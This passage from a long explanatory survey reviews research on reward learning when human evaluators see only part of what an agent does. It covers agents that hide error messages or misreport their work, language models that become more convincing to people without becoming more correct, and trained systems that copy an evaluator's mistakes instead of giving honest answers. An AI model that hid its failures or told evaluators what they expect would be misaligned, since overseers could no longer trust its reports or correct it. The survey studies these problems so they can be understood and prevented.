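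Some automata are easier for an agent to follow than others. An automaton that records only whether the last digit was 0 or 1 has two states, like parity, but every 0 leads to the same state regardless of the previous one, so the agent needs to remember just one symbol. In a *permutation automaton*, such as parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the effect of the first symbol never disappears and the agent has to keep a running record.

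Allchin trained agents with PPO on 153 new automata, 103 of them permutation automata. An automaton counted as failing the state probe if average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5. The table shows how many automata had each outcome. A return counted as high if it was at least 85% of the best.

| Type of automaton | Failed the state probe | State recovered, lower return | State recovered, high return |
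|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed the probe. This figure was fairly stable across different kinds of probe and thresholds for recovery, but it does not estimate how often such failures happen in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata that an agent can barely steer, which make up only about 1% of suitable automata drawn at random. Among real-world examples, an automaton for checking the digits of product barcodes was a permutation automaton and failed the probe. Agents learned all seven automata extracted from records of administrative and medical processes, none of which were permutation automata.

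The probe failed to recover the state in 106 automata, and agents earned a high return on only 2 of them. Agents earned a high return on 28 automata in total, and the probe recovered the state in the other 26. High reward was therefore fairly good evidence, though not proof, that an agent had learned the state. A low reward is harder to interpret. On a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe recovered the state well, but the agent earned only 41% of the best return.

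Allchin trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a seven-state task. Five of six runs came close to the best possible return, but four of those later collapsed to below random play. In one collapsed model, a probe could still identify the state with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 14% to 20%, so the network still held information that its policy no longer used well.

Allchin proposes that the permutation failures occur because later randomness hides the effect of early actions. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about the agent's earlier actions. If the agent does not yet react to the symbols it sees, an early action can affect the reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. An agent that has begun to react to the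 symbols can avoid this problem, so the argument explains why learning starts slowly but does not prove that it must fail.

In a task about divisibility by five, occasional hints about the state raised agents' return from 50% to 90% of the best. Allchin supplied the hints by adding a symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Training the agents to predict this symbol as well brought the probe up to about the level achieved by training directly on the state. It also raised the return on episodes longer than those in training from 61% to 80% of the best. Predicting the symbol when it was pure noise did not help.

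### Agents that see the answer after every game

An agent can also miss a pattern that runs through a series of tasks. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built series of ten short games that share a fact the agent isn't told. In each game of one series, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The hidden fact is that the number is always either 137 or 793. The usual strategy of halving the range takes up to ten guesses, but an agent that notices the repetition needs at most two.

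The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since been superseded. When three numbers kept recurring and the prompt did not mention a pattern, all three models often still began later games by guessing the midpoint of the full range. In another series, Gemini's prompt included a hint that the numbers might follow a pattern. Before the tenth game, Gemini noted that the previous nine numbers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, far below the upper limit of 10,365, but it then guessed 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. The earlier games were already in its context, so retrieving them would not have helped.

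Practice with whole series of games helped. Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on single guessing games and another on series of ten, with a reward for the total score. The first scored 3.36 and the second 5.78, out of a possible total of just under 10. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model needs practice in using earlier material before retrieval helps much.

In a further experiment, Mittal and colleagues varied the feedback agents received between games. Some agents received only their result, such as whether they had won, while others also saw the correct answer, even after a loss. The researchers trained agents on four kinds of game under each condition and evaluated them under both. The table gives the average total score over ten games.

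| Feedback in training | Evaluated with answers shown | Evaluated with results only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 8.940 | 8.431 |
| Results only | 9.044 | 8.895 |

Agents trained with the answers lost about half a point when the answers were no longer available, while those trained on results alone lost 0.149. The two groups differed by about 0.1 with the answers available, which could be chance given six training runs each, and by 0.46 without them, about three times the standard error.

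One likely reason is that an agent that always sees the answer doesn't have to work out the pattern from its own play. This matters most after a failure. In one of the games, candidates appear one at a time and the agent must choose the best without going back. If it chooses too early, it never sees the rest and can't tell from the result alone where the best one was. An agent trained without answers has to infer the pattern from the games in which it chose well. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it involved only one model and hidden patterns the agents had encountered in training.

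### What a later target can draw on

An agent given a new target after training can use a fact from that training only if the agent encountered the fact, the agent or its developers stored it, and something can retrieve it during the new task. Developers can check these conditions separately by searching the training records for the fact, and by asking the agent for it directly or training a probe to detect it. They can then put the relevant record in the agent's context and see whether the agent completes the task.

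If the agent succeeds only when it can see the record of a training episode, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help it succeed without the record. Developers could instead generate new training examples from the old ones, such as reversed facts or routes to other objects. The agent then wouldn't have to search its memory later, but developers would have to guess in advance which targets will matter. Retrieval avoids that guess because it happens after the target is known, though it requires keeping the original episodes and finding the right one.

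## Feedback from people who see only part of what the agent did

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People gave feedback on videos of its attempts. Sometimes they rewarded the wrong behaviour because they believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

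The maze agents in the previous section gained nothing in training by learning routes to the objects they passed. But an agent that knows more than its evaluator can use the extra information to get better feedback, by making its work look better than it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces in this situation. In the paper's model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest.

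### True return and apparent return

Call everything that happens in an episode a history, *h*. Its true return, G(h), is its total reward according to what the evaluator really values. She sees only a log, O(h), and several histories may leave the same log. After reading a log *o*, she assigns each history h′ a probability B(h′ | o). The *apparent return* of a history is the average true return of the histories she considers possible:

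G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′), summed over all histories h′

Lang and colleagues write the sum as B·G, where B is a table with a row for each log and a column for each history. Suppose the evaluator thinks a log has a 70% chance of coming from a history with a return of 10 and a 30% chance of coming from one with a return of 0. Both histories then have an apparent return of 7.

The evaluator gives feedback by comparing pairs of logs. Her choices follow the formula Brown and Young used for their maze agents' choices between two objects, with βd in place of the difference in scores. Here *d* is the difference in apparent return, and β measures how consistently she picks the log she rates higher. With enough comparisons, a learner can infer *d* from her choices.

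An evaluator who saw everything would reveal G in this way, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Standard training assumes that she sees everything. If she sees only logs, training recovers G_obs instead, and the agent learns to maximise its average apparent return, J_obs, rather than its average true return, J. G_obs is a coarse objective because it gives the same score to all histories that leave the same log.

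The evaluator can be wrong about a history in either direction:

- The overestimation error is E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h)).
- The underestimation error is E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h)).

The evaluator in this model is idealized, since she knows what she values and averages correctly over her beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

### An agent that can hide its errors

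In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation is worth 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard any error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further *r*, which represents how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and success always appears in the log.

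When the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failed attempt, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure, the apparent return is 1 − p_H(5 + r) in both cases.

The table shows average returns for two sets of values, both with r = 1. In the first, the attempt has an even chance of success and the evaluator is undecided about the ambiguous log (p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5). In the second, the attempt will probably fail and she is very suspicious of the log (p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9).

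| After installing the drivers | True return, even chance | Apparent return, even chance | True return, likely failure | Apparent return, likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If the agent has an even chance of success, it should try CUDA and log any errors, but training selects for hiding the errors because that looks better. If the attempt will probably fail, the agent should stop. Training instead selects for trying anyway and logging the errors, because stopping looks very bad to a suspicious evaluator, while logged errors at least show that the agent isn't hiding anything.

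Two thresholds determine the outcome. Trying CUDA is worthwhile if p > 1/3. Hiding errors looks better than logging them if

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the agent stops hiding its errors only if the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure. If she dislikes hidden failures much more, with r = 20, she needs to be only 20% sure.

Training selects the right policy when p is above 1/3 and p_H is above its threshold. When p is below 1/3 and success is possible, training never selects it. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas an agent that tries CUDA and hides errors leaves that log only when it fails, and otherwise shows a success. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping, however suspicious the evaluator is.

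### Detail that nobody wanted

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default installation command logs only errors. A verbose option also logs success, but its output is long and the evaluator would rather not see it. Relative to stopping after Python, installing NumPy with the default command is worth 5, installing it with the verbose option is worth 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the long output, and a failed installation is worth −1.

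Here the ambiguous log mentions only Python. Let p_D be the probability the evaluator gives to a quiet success, as opposed to the agent having stopped. Suppose that p = 0.5 and r = 1. On average, quiet installation is then worth 2 more than stopping, and verbose installation 1.5 more, so the agent should install NumPy quietly. What training selects depends on whether p_D is above or below

q = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

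which is 0.3 with these numbers. If the evaluator is more trusting than that, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If she is less trusting, it uses the verbose option to prove that it did the work.

Training does not select quiet installation at any level of trust. A quiet success leaves the same log as stopping, and a failure leaves a worse one, so stopping always looks better. Lang and colleagues also construct a small example in which training would not lead to the best action however the evaluator answered the comparisons, even if she chose her answers strategically.

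### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the best true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference. They compare overjustification to a PhD student spending an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

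Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that maximizes only apparent return with one that maximizes only true return. If a given state always produces the same observation, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any history, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over the histories that a policy π produces gives

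Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Let π* be the truly optimal policy and π_obs the one that training selects. Since π_obs looks better than π* but is actually worse, J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. It follows that

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If overestimation has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if underestimation has fallen, it shows overjustification.

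In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, hiding errors looks 1 better than logging them but is actually 0.5 worse. This gap of 1.5 comes entirely from increased overestimation. When failure is likely, the open attempt looks 1.9 better than stopping but is actually 3.5 worse. This gap of 5.4 comes entirely from reduced underestimation.

The definitions of deception and overjustification are broader than their names suggest. If p_D is 0.9 in the NumPy example, an agent that stops after Python shows both failures. Its overestimation error is 4.5, which fits the idea of deception well. It also counts as overjustifying, although it has justified nothing, because an evaluator cannot underestimate work that the agent never did. The definition of deception that Lang and colleagues use does not require intention, only that a system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something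 other than the truth.

An agent may even hide problems it did not cause. In another of their examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. The agent could collect a reward on its way to the final state, but the detour would reveal where it started. If the starting state is bad enough, training selects the direct route, which gives up the reward and leaves the evaluator unsure where the agent started.

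These failures occur because the evaluator does not adjust her beliefs to what the agent has learned to do. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J if she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. In the CUDA example, she would then read every drivers-only log from an error-hiding agent as a failure, and the apparent return from hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. But evaluators rarely know an agent's policy exactly, and finding out what the agent does is usually part of their job.

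Changing the training algorithm may not help either. The same failures arise with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes the evaluator saw everything. If the learner instead has exact information about what she saw and what she believes after each log, it can look for a return function that would explain her choices given those beliefs.

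Theorem 5.2 describes what it can find. A return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where *c* is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. First, after every log, G′ must average to zero over the histories the evaluator has in mind. Second, G′ must be a return that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback of this kind can decide between the alternatives.

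The CUDA example has a large ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and its reward is 10 either way. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, rewards of 30 for success with errors hidden and −10 for success with errors logged also average 10, so they would lead to exactly the same comparisons. If the chance of success is one half, a learner that settled on these rewards would conclude that hiding errors is worth 13 on average and logging them −6.5. The 30 could be made as large as we like by lowering the −10 to keep the average at 10.

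In the NumPy example, the evaluator's feedback fully determines the return, even though one log is ambiguous. Comparing failed NumPy installations with and without Python shows how much the evaluator values Python. Adding that amount to the value of an empty log gives the value of stopping after Python. When p_D is 0.1, the evaluator rates the ambiguous log 0.5 above the value of stopping after Python, so a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping there. This works because the rewards belong to states that also appear in histories the evaluator can identify.

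Duration can also resolve an ambiguity. Suppose two hidden states look identical to the evaluator, but the agent tends to stay longer in one of them. Her belief about which state the agent was in then depends on how long the uninformative stretch of the log lasts. Her ratings of short and long stretches therefore reflect different mixtures of the two states, which can be enough to work out the value of each.

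### Experiments with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on the two installation tasks. For each of the 28 pairs of histories, they calculated how often a simulated evaluator would prefer one log to the other. They then fitted a reward to those frequencies and computed the best policy for it. The standard learner assumed that the evaluator saw everything, while the belief-aware learner was given the evaluator's exact beliefs. The penalty *r* was 1 throughout, and ten training runs gave the same policy every time.

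| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | p_H = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | p_H = 0.9 | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 0.5 | p_D = 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | p_D = 0.1 | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

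The standard learner failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware learner failed in one. The theory explains its two successes with NumPy, where the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the reward. In both CUDA cases, several rewards fit the feedback equally well, and Lang and colleagues attribute its one success there to luck.

The researchers also varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs to see where the standard learner changed its behaviour. For CUDA, it switched exactly where the theory predicted, but for NumPy it chose verbose installation in four cases where it should have stopped.

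These experiments confirm the calculations but provide little evidence of how well the method would work with people, because nobody can give a learner an exact table of a real person's beliefs. Theorem 5.4 partly addresses this problem by showing that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The error in the inferred return is at most the product of the size of the belief error, the size of the true return, and a factor that grows when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish some returns.

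In the NumPy example, an error of three percentage points in the assumed belief can bring back the original failure. Suppose p_D is really 0.1 but the learner assumes 0.13. It will infer that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.13, or about 3.8, more than stopping. It will correctly infer that a verbose success is worth 4 more than stopping, because the verbose log is unambiguous. It therefore selects the verbose option.

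A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can do worse than standard training if several rewards still fit the evaluator's choices and beliefs. In one example with three actions, standard training finds the best action, but some of the rewards that fit favour a worse one. A belief-aware learner therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as acting cautiously when those rewards favour different actions.

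Developers could also give evaluators more information. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what happened, but this helps only if the agent answers honestly.

### Beliefs about features

A table of beliefs with a column for every possible history would be impossibly large for any realistic task, and people do not think like this. Someone reviewing an agent's work is more likely to judge a few general properties, such as whether the software works. Lang and Forré therefore describe both the agent's behaviour and the evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*.

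Each feature has a true strength in a history, λ(h). After an observation, the evaluator believes the feature has strength ε(o). She also assigns each feature a value R. The true return is the sum of λ(h) × R over all features, and her rating is the same sum with ε(o) in place of λ(h).

Suppose one feature for the robot hand is whether it has grasped the ball, and the evaluator gives a rating of 1 to a video in which she wrongly believes it has. Standard training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A learner with access to her belief would instead assign a value of 1 to grasping, so the behaviour in the video would get no reward because the hand hasn't grasped the ball.

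Ratings may still leave some values undetermined. Suppose the person rating a cleaning robot always believes that a room is exactly as tidy as it is clean. Her ratings then show how much she values the two features together but not how much she values each one, so a learner couldn't score a room that was clean but untidy. If some observations lead her to believe that a room is clean but untidy, the learner can use her ratings to work out the separate values. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity of this kind remains.

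Their framework also covers evaluators who see everything the agent did but can't judge it. For example, a mathematician may see an entire attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Showing her more of the agent's work would not help, but a learner could in principle still account for her mistaken belief about the proof.

Developers don't know which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute set of features can be good enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of ratings that the evaluator's own features allow, and if the resulting model is complete. They suggest looking for such features inside large pretrained models. A larger set is more likely to cover the evaluator's features, but the model is then harder to make complete because the ratings have to determine more values. The proposal is theoretical, and the main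 difficulty in practice is finding out what the evaluator believes about each observation.

### Hidden states on the learner's side

The learner may also be the one that lacks information. A chatbot, for instance, sees a user's words but not the goals or beliefs behind them. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that must estimate such hidden states before it can interpret people's preferences. It estimates them using a learned, slightly inaccurate model of how the hidden state changes and what observations it produces.

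The error could grow with every step, because each estimate builds on the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on the average error after *t* steps:

error ≤ c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

Here *c* reflects how wrong the learned model is. κ_P measures how much the likely next states overlap for different current states, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, so the error stays below 2c however long the interaction lasts.

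The guarantee requires α to be less than 1, so the influence of past hidden states must fade fairly quickly. If a user's goal never changes during a conversation, different goals lead to entirely different next states, so κ_P is 0 and the guarantee does not apply. This seems a serious limitation for chatbots, whose users often want the same thing throughout.

Zolnouri and Cayci then divide the error in the learned reward into three parts. One comes from having too few comparisons, one from the wrong model of the hidden state, and one from a correction that keeps the calculation stable. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first. In the CUDA example, more comparisons would only reinforce the standard learner's estimate that hiding errors is better.

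### Answers that were more convincing but no more correct

The theory does not establish how often these failures occur with real language models and real people. The main experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which the *International AI Safety Report* cites as an example of models becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

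In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

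Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other had learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of its available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward also correlated more strongly with their judgments (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

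Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but people approved of the answers more often. The last column of the table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
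| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The evaluators were still careful with the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the reading model's answers sometimes supported one option and then switched to the other. After training, they supported the same option throughout, and their invented evidence was more plausible.

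The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Later work on coding agents uses hidden tests to measure this gap.

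As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the effect. However, even feedback that is always correct during training does not guarantee honest answers later (see the next section).

The reading results have a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which the reviewers estimate was too little to determine the right answer in almost nine cases out of ten. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still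 teach it to sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, revised prompts and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as it had in the original setup. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings. Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a person who has no time to read it.

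Withholding the passage from the judge is a reasonable way to imitate a rushed evaluator, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should also lack it. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent knows what happened and the evaluator doesn't, but in the reading task, usually neither the model nor its judge had enough information. The results show that rewarding a model for convincing an uninformed judge can make it more convincing to people, but not that a model able to find the right answer would learn to mislead people instead.

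The programming results are stronger evidence. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect.

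## A proof that correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models misled people much less often. But developers can do this only for questions they can check, and a capable system may also know things they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem of training a system to report those things.

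In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense have computed what would happen to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

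The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would give the same answers in all of them. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would conclude. After a theft that nobody could detect, the translator says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is still there. If people mislabel some simple cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

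Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems.

### What the weather reporter and its developers can see

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, which connect variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables represent features of the environment, the agent's decisions, and the rewards it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

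The diagram for the weather reporter has these variables:

- M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- Y is whether the sun was shining.
- Q is the question, and D is the agent's answer.
- U is the reward.

Arrows run from Y to the measurements, because sunshine affects them. Arrows also run from the question and the measurements to D, because the agent sees them, and to U, because the developers use them to check the answer. No arrow runs from Y to D or U, because neither the agent nor the developers observe the sunshine. The agent can still infer from a report of warm, dry weather that the day was probably sunny.

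A distribution shift changes the rule that sets one or more variables. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". An agent is *robustly capable* if, under every possible shift, its policy earns the highest expected reward available. Suppose the developers check answers about wind against a second weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the jam will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. No real system does this well under every shift, so the theorems describe an ideal.

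### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the agent's best guess. Write o for what the agent observes and Pr_A for probability according to the agent's own model of the world. The answer D = y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

A weather reporter that gives sunshine a 60% chance and rain and fog 20% each is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if the day was foggy.

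Friedl and colleagues describe two football referees who are honest but wrong. The first lacks information. He trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and follows them when they are mistaken. The second has a bad model of the world. He thinks someone has bribed his linesmen, who are in fact perfect, so he overrules a correct call.

If an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones (Theorem 4.1). The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent close to robust capability must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Once that model gives the true answer a probability above one half, the agent's best guess is always right.

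Rewarding true answers is a good incentive for honesty, because even a poorly informed agent maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. But the incentive lasts only while the agent is earning the reward. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best to bid what the object is worth to them, because the winner will actually receive it. By contrast, an AI system may gain nothing from an honest answer after deployment, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

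### Goals with the same best policies

Let S be the set of distributions available for training. The environment is *ambiguous* between the training reward U and another reward Ũ if, for every distribution in S, the same policies are optimal for both, even if the rewards differ in size. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. In the original CoinRun levels, for instance, training was ambiguous between getting the coin and reaching the end, and the two goals diverged when the coin was moved.

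Lemma 1 applies to any training method that might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ outside S.

The proof considers an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, the agent's behaviour on S is also optimal for U, so the method might produce this agent. Where Ũ and U diverge, it still pursues Ũ skilfully and does very badly on U, which is goal misgeneralisation.

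### Mistakes in training and mistakes afterwards

To apply this to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, who forms an opinion E about the right answer and rewards the agent for matching it. U is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct.

The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question and distribution in training, the agent's observations point to one answer as the most likely truth and to a different one as the evaluator's most likely opinion:

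argmax Pr(E = y | Q, o) ≠ argmax Pr(Y = y | Q, o)

Here argmax means the value of y with the highest probability.

**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.

The agent gets the most reward by matching the evaluator's answer, so an optimal policy gives the answer the evaluator is likely to give. A robustly capable agent therefore gives an answer it does not believe, because its accurate model of the world leads it to assign a higher probability to a different one.

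Random mistakes don't have this effect unless the reviewer makes them more than half the time. Suppose a code reviewer passes 30% of programs with a certain fault, and nothing the agent can see predicts which ones. The agent does best by calling every such program faulty, which matches the reviewer 70% of the time. If the reviewer passed 60% of them, the agent would do better by calling them all correct. Even at 30%, if the reviewer passes exactly the faulty programs longer than 200 lines, the agent can see which ones those are and does better by calling them correct.

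**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a reward for giving the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent observes, with a reward for matching the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the two rewards favour the same answers and the environment is ambiguous between them. They diverge on the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, and the result then follows from Lemma 1.

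The theorems guarantee that training produces an evaluation simulator if learnable mistakes occur in training, because an honest agent loses reward. If the mistakes occur only outside training, an honest agent and a simulator earn the same reward, so training could produce either.

### Two hundred programs

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an agent trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether programs are correct. Some made-up numbers show how the theorems apply. Suppose there are 100 easy programs, which the engineer always judges correctly, and 100 subtle ones, 40 of which the engineer misjudges. The honest checker in the table can always tell whether a program works.

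| Programs | Honest checker, right answers | Simulator, right answers | Honest checker, matches with reviewer | Simulator, matches with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 subtle | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

If training uses only the easy programs, both agents get perfect scores, as in Theorem 5.2. A developer who then asks the same reviewer to test both agents on the subtle programs will prefer the simulator, which scores 100 to the other agent's 60.

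Adding the subtle programs to training, with the reviewer's labels, makes the problem worse. The honest checker now matches 160 of the 200 labels, while the simulator matches all of them. If the reviewer's 40 mistakes are predictable, Theorem 5.1 applies and a robustly capable agent will copy them. A developer who cannot improve the labels may therefore be better off leaving the subtle programs out.

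Theorem 5.1 covers only agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training may stop slightly short of that, as it did in the mazes. If the reviewer made one predictable mistake in 200 programs, an honest checker would still match 99.5% of the labels, so training that stops short could produce either agent.

### Paying for an unchecked verdict

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models on a reward with a predictable mistake built in. In one task, the model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, even if the program has a bug. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails.

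If a model proves a bug with probability p and earns reward r for each proof, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, while calling the program correct earns b. The model should therefore stay honest if pr/b is above 1. One of the coding models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so r had to be at least about 1.36 times b.

This rule worked fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it under seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run that started with pr/b above 1, the model ended up giving the honest verdict in more than 20% of the cases that called for it. Most runs that started well below 1 collapsed, ending at 20% or less. Some that started just below 1 recovered because the models got better at proving their verdicts. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average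 reward at the start, every run that started below 1 collapsed.

On one set of logic puzzles, a simple probe could still read the right answer from the internal activity of models that had stopped giving it. Theorem 5.1 describes this gap between belief and answer, although these models were far from robustly capable.

The experiment also shows that a developer can sometimes offset a known mistake by giving a larger reward for the honest verdict. Theorem 5.1 rules this out because its reward is the same for matching either verdict. But too large a reward causes the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, both coding models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

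### What indifference means

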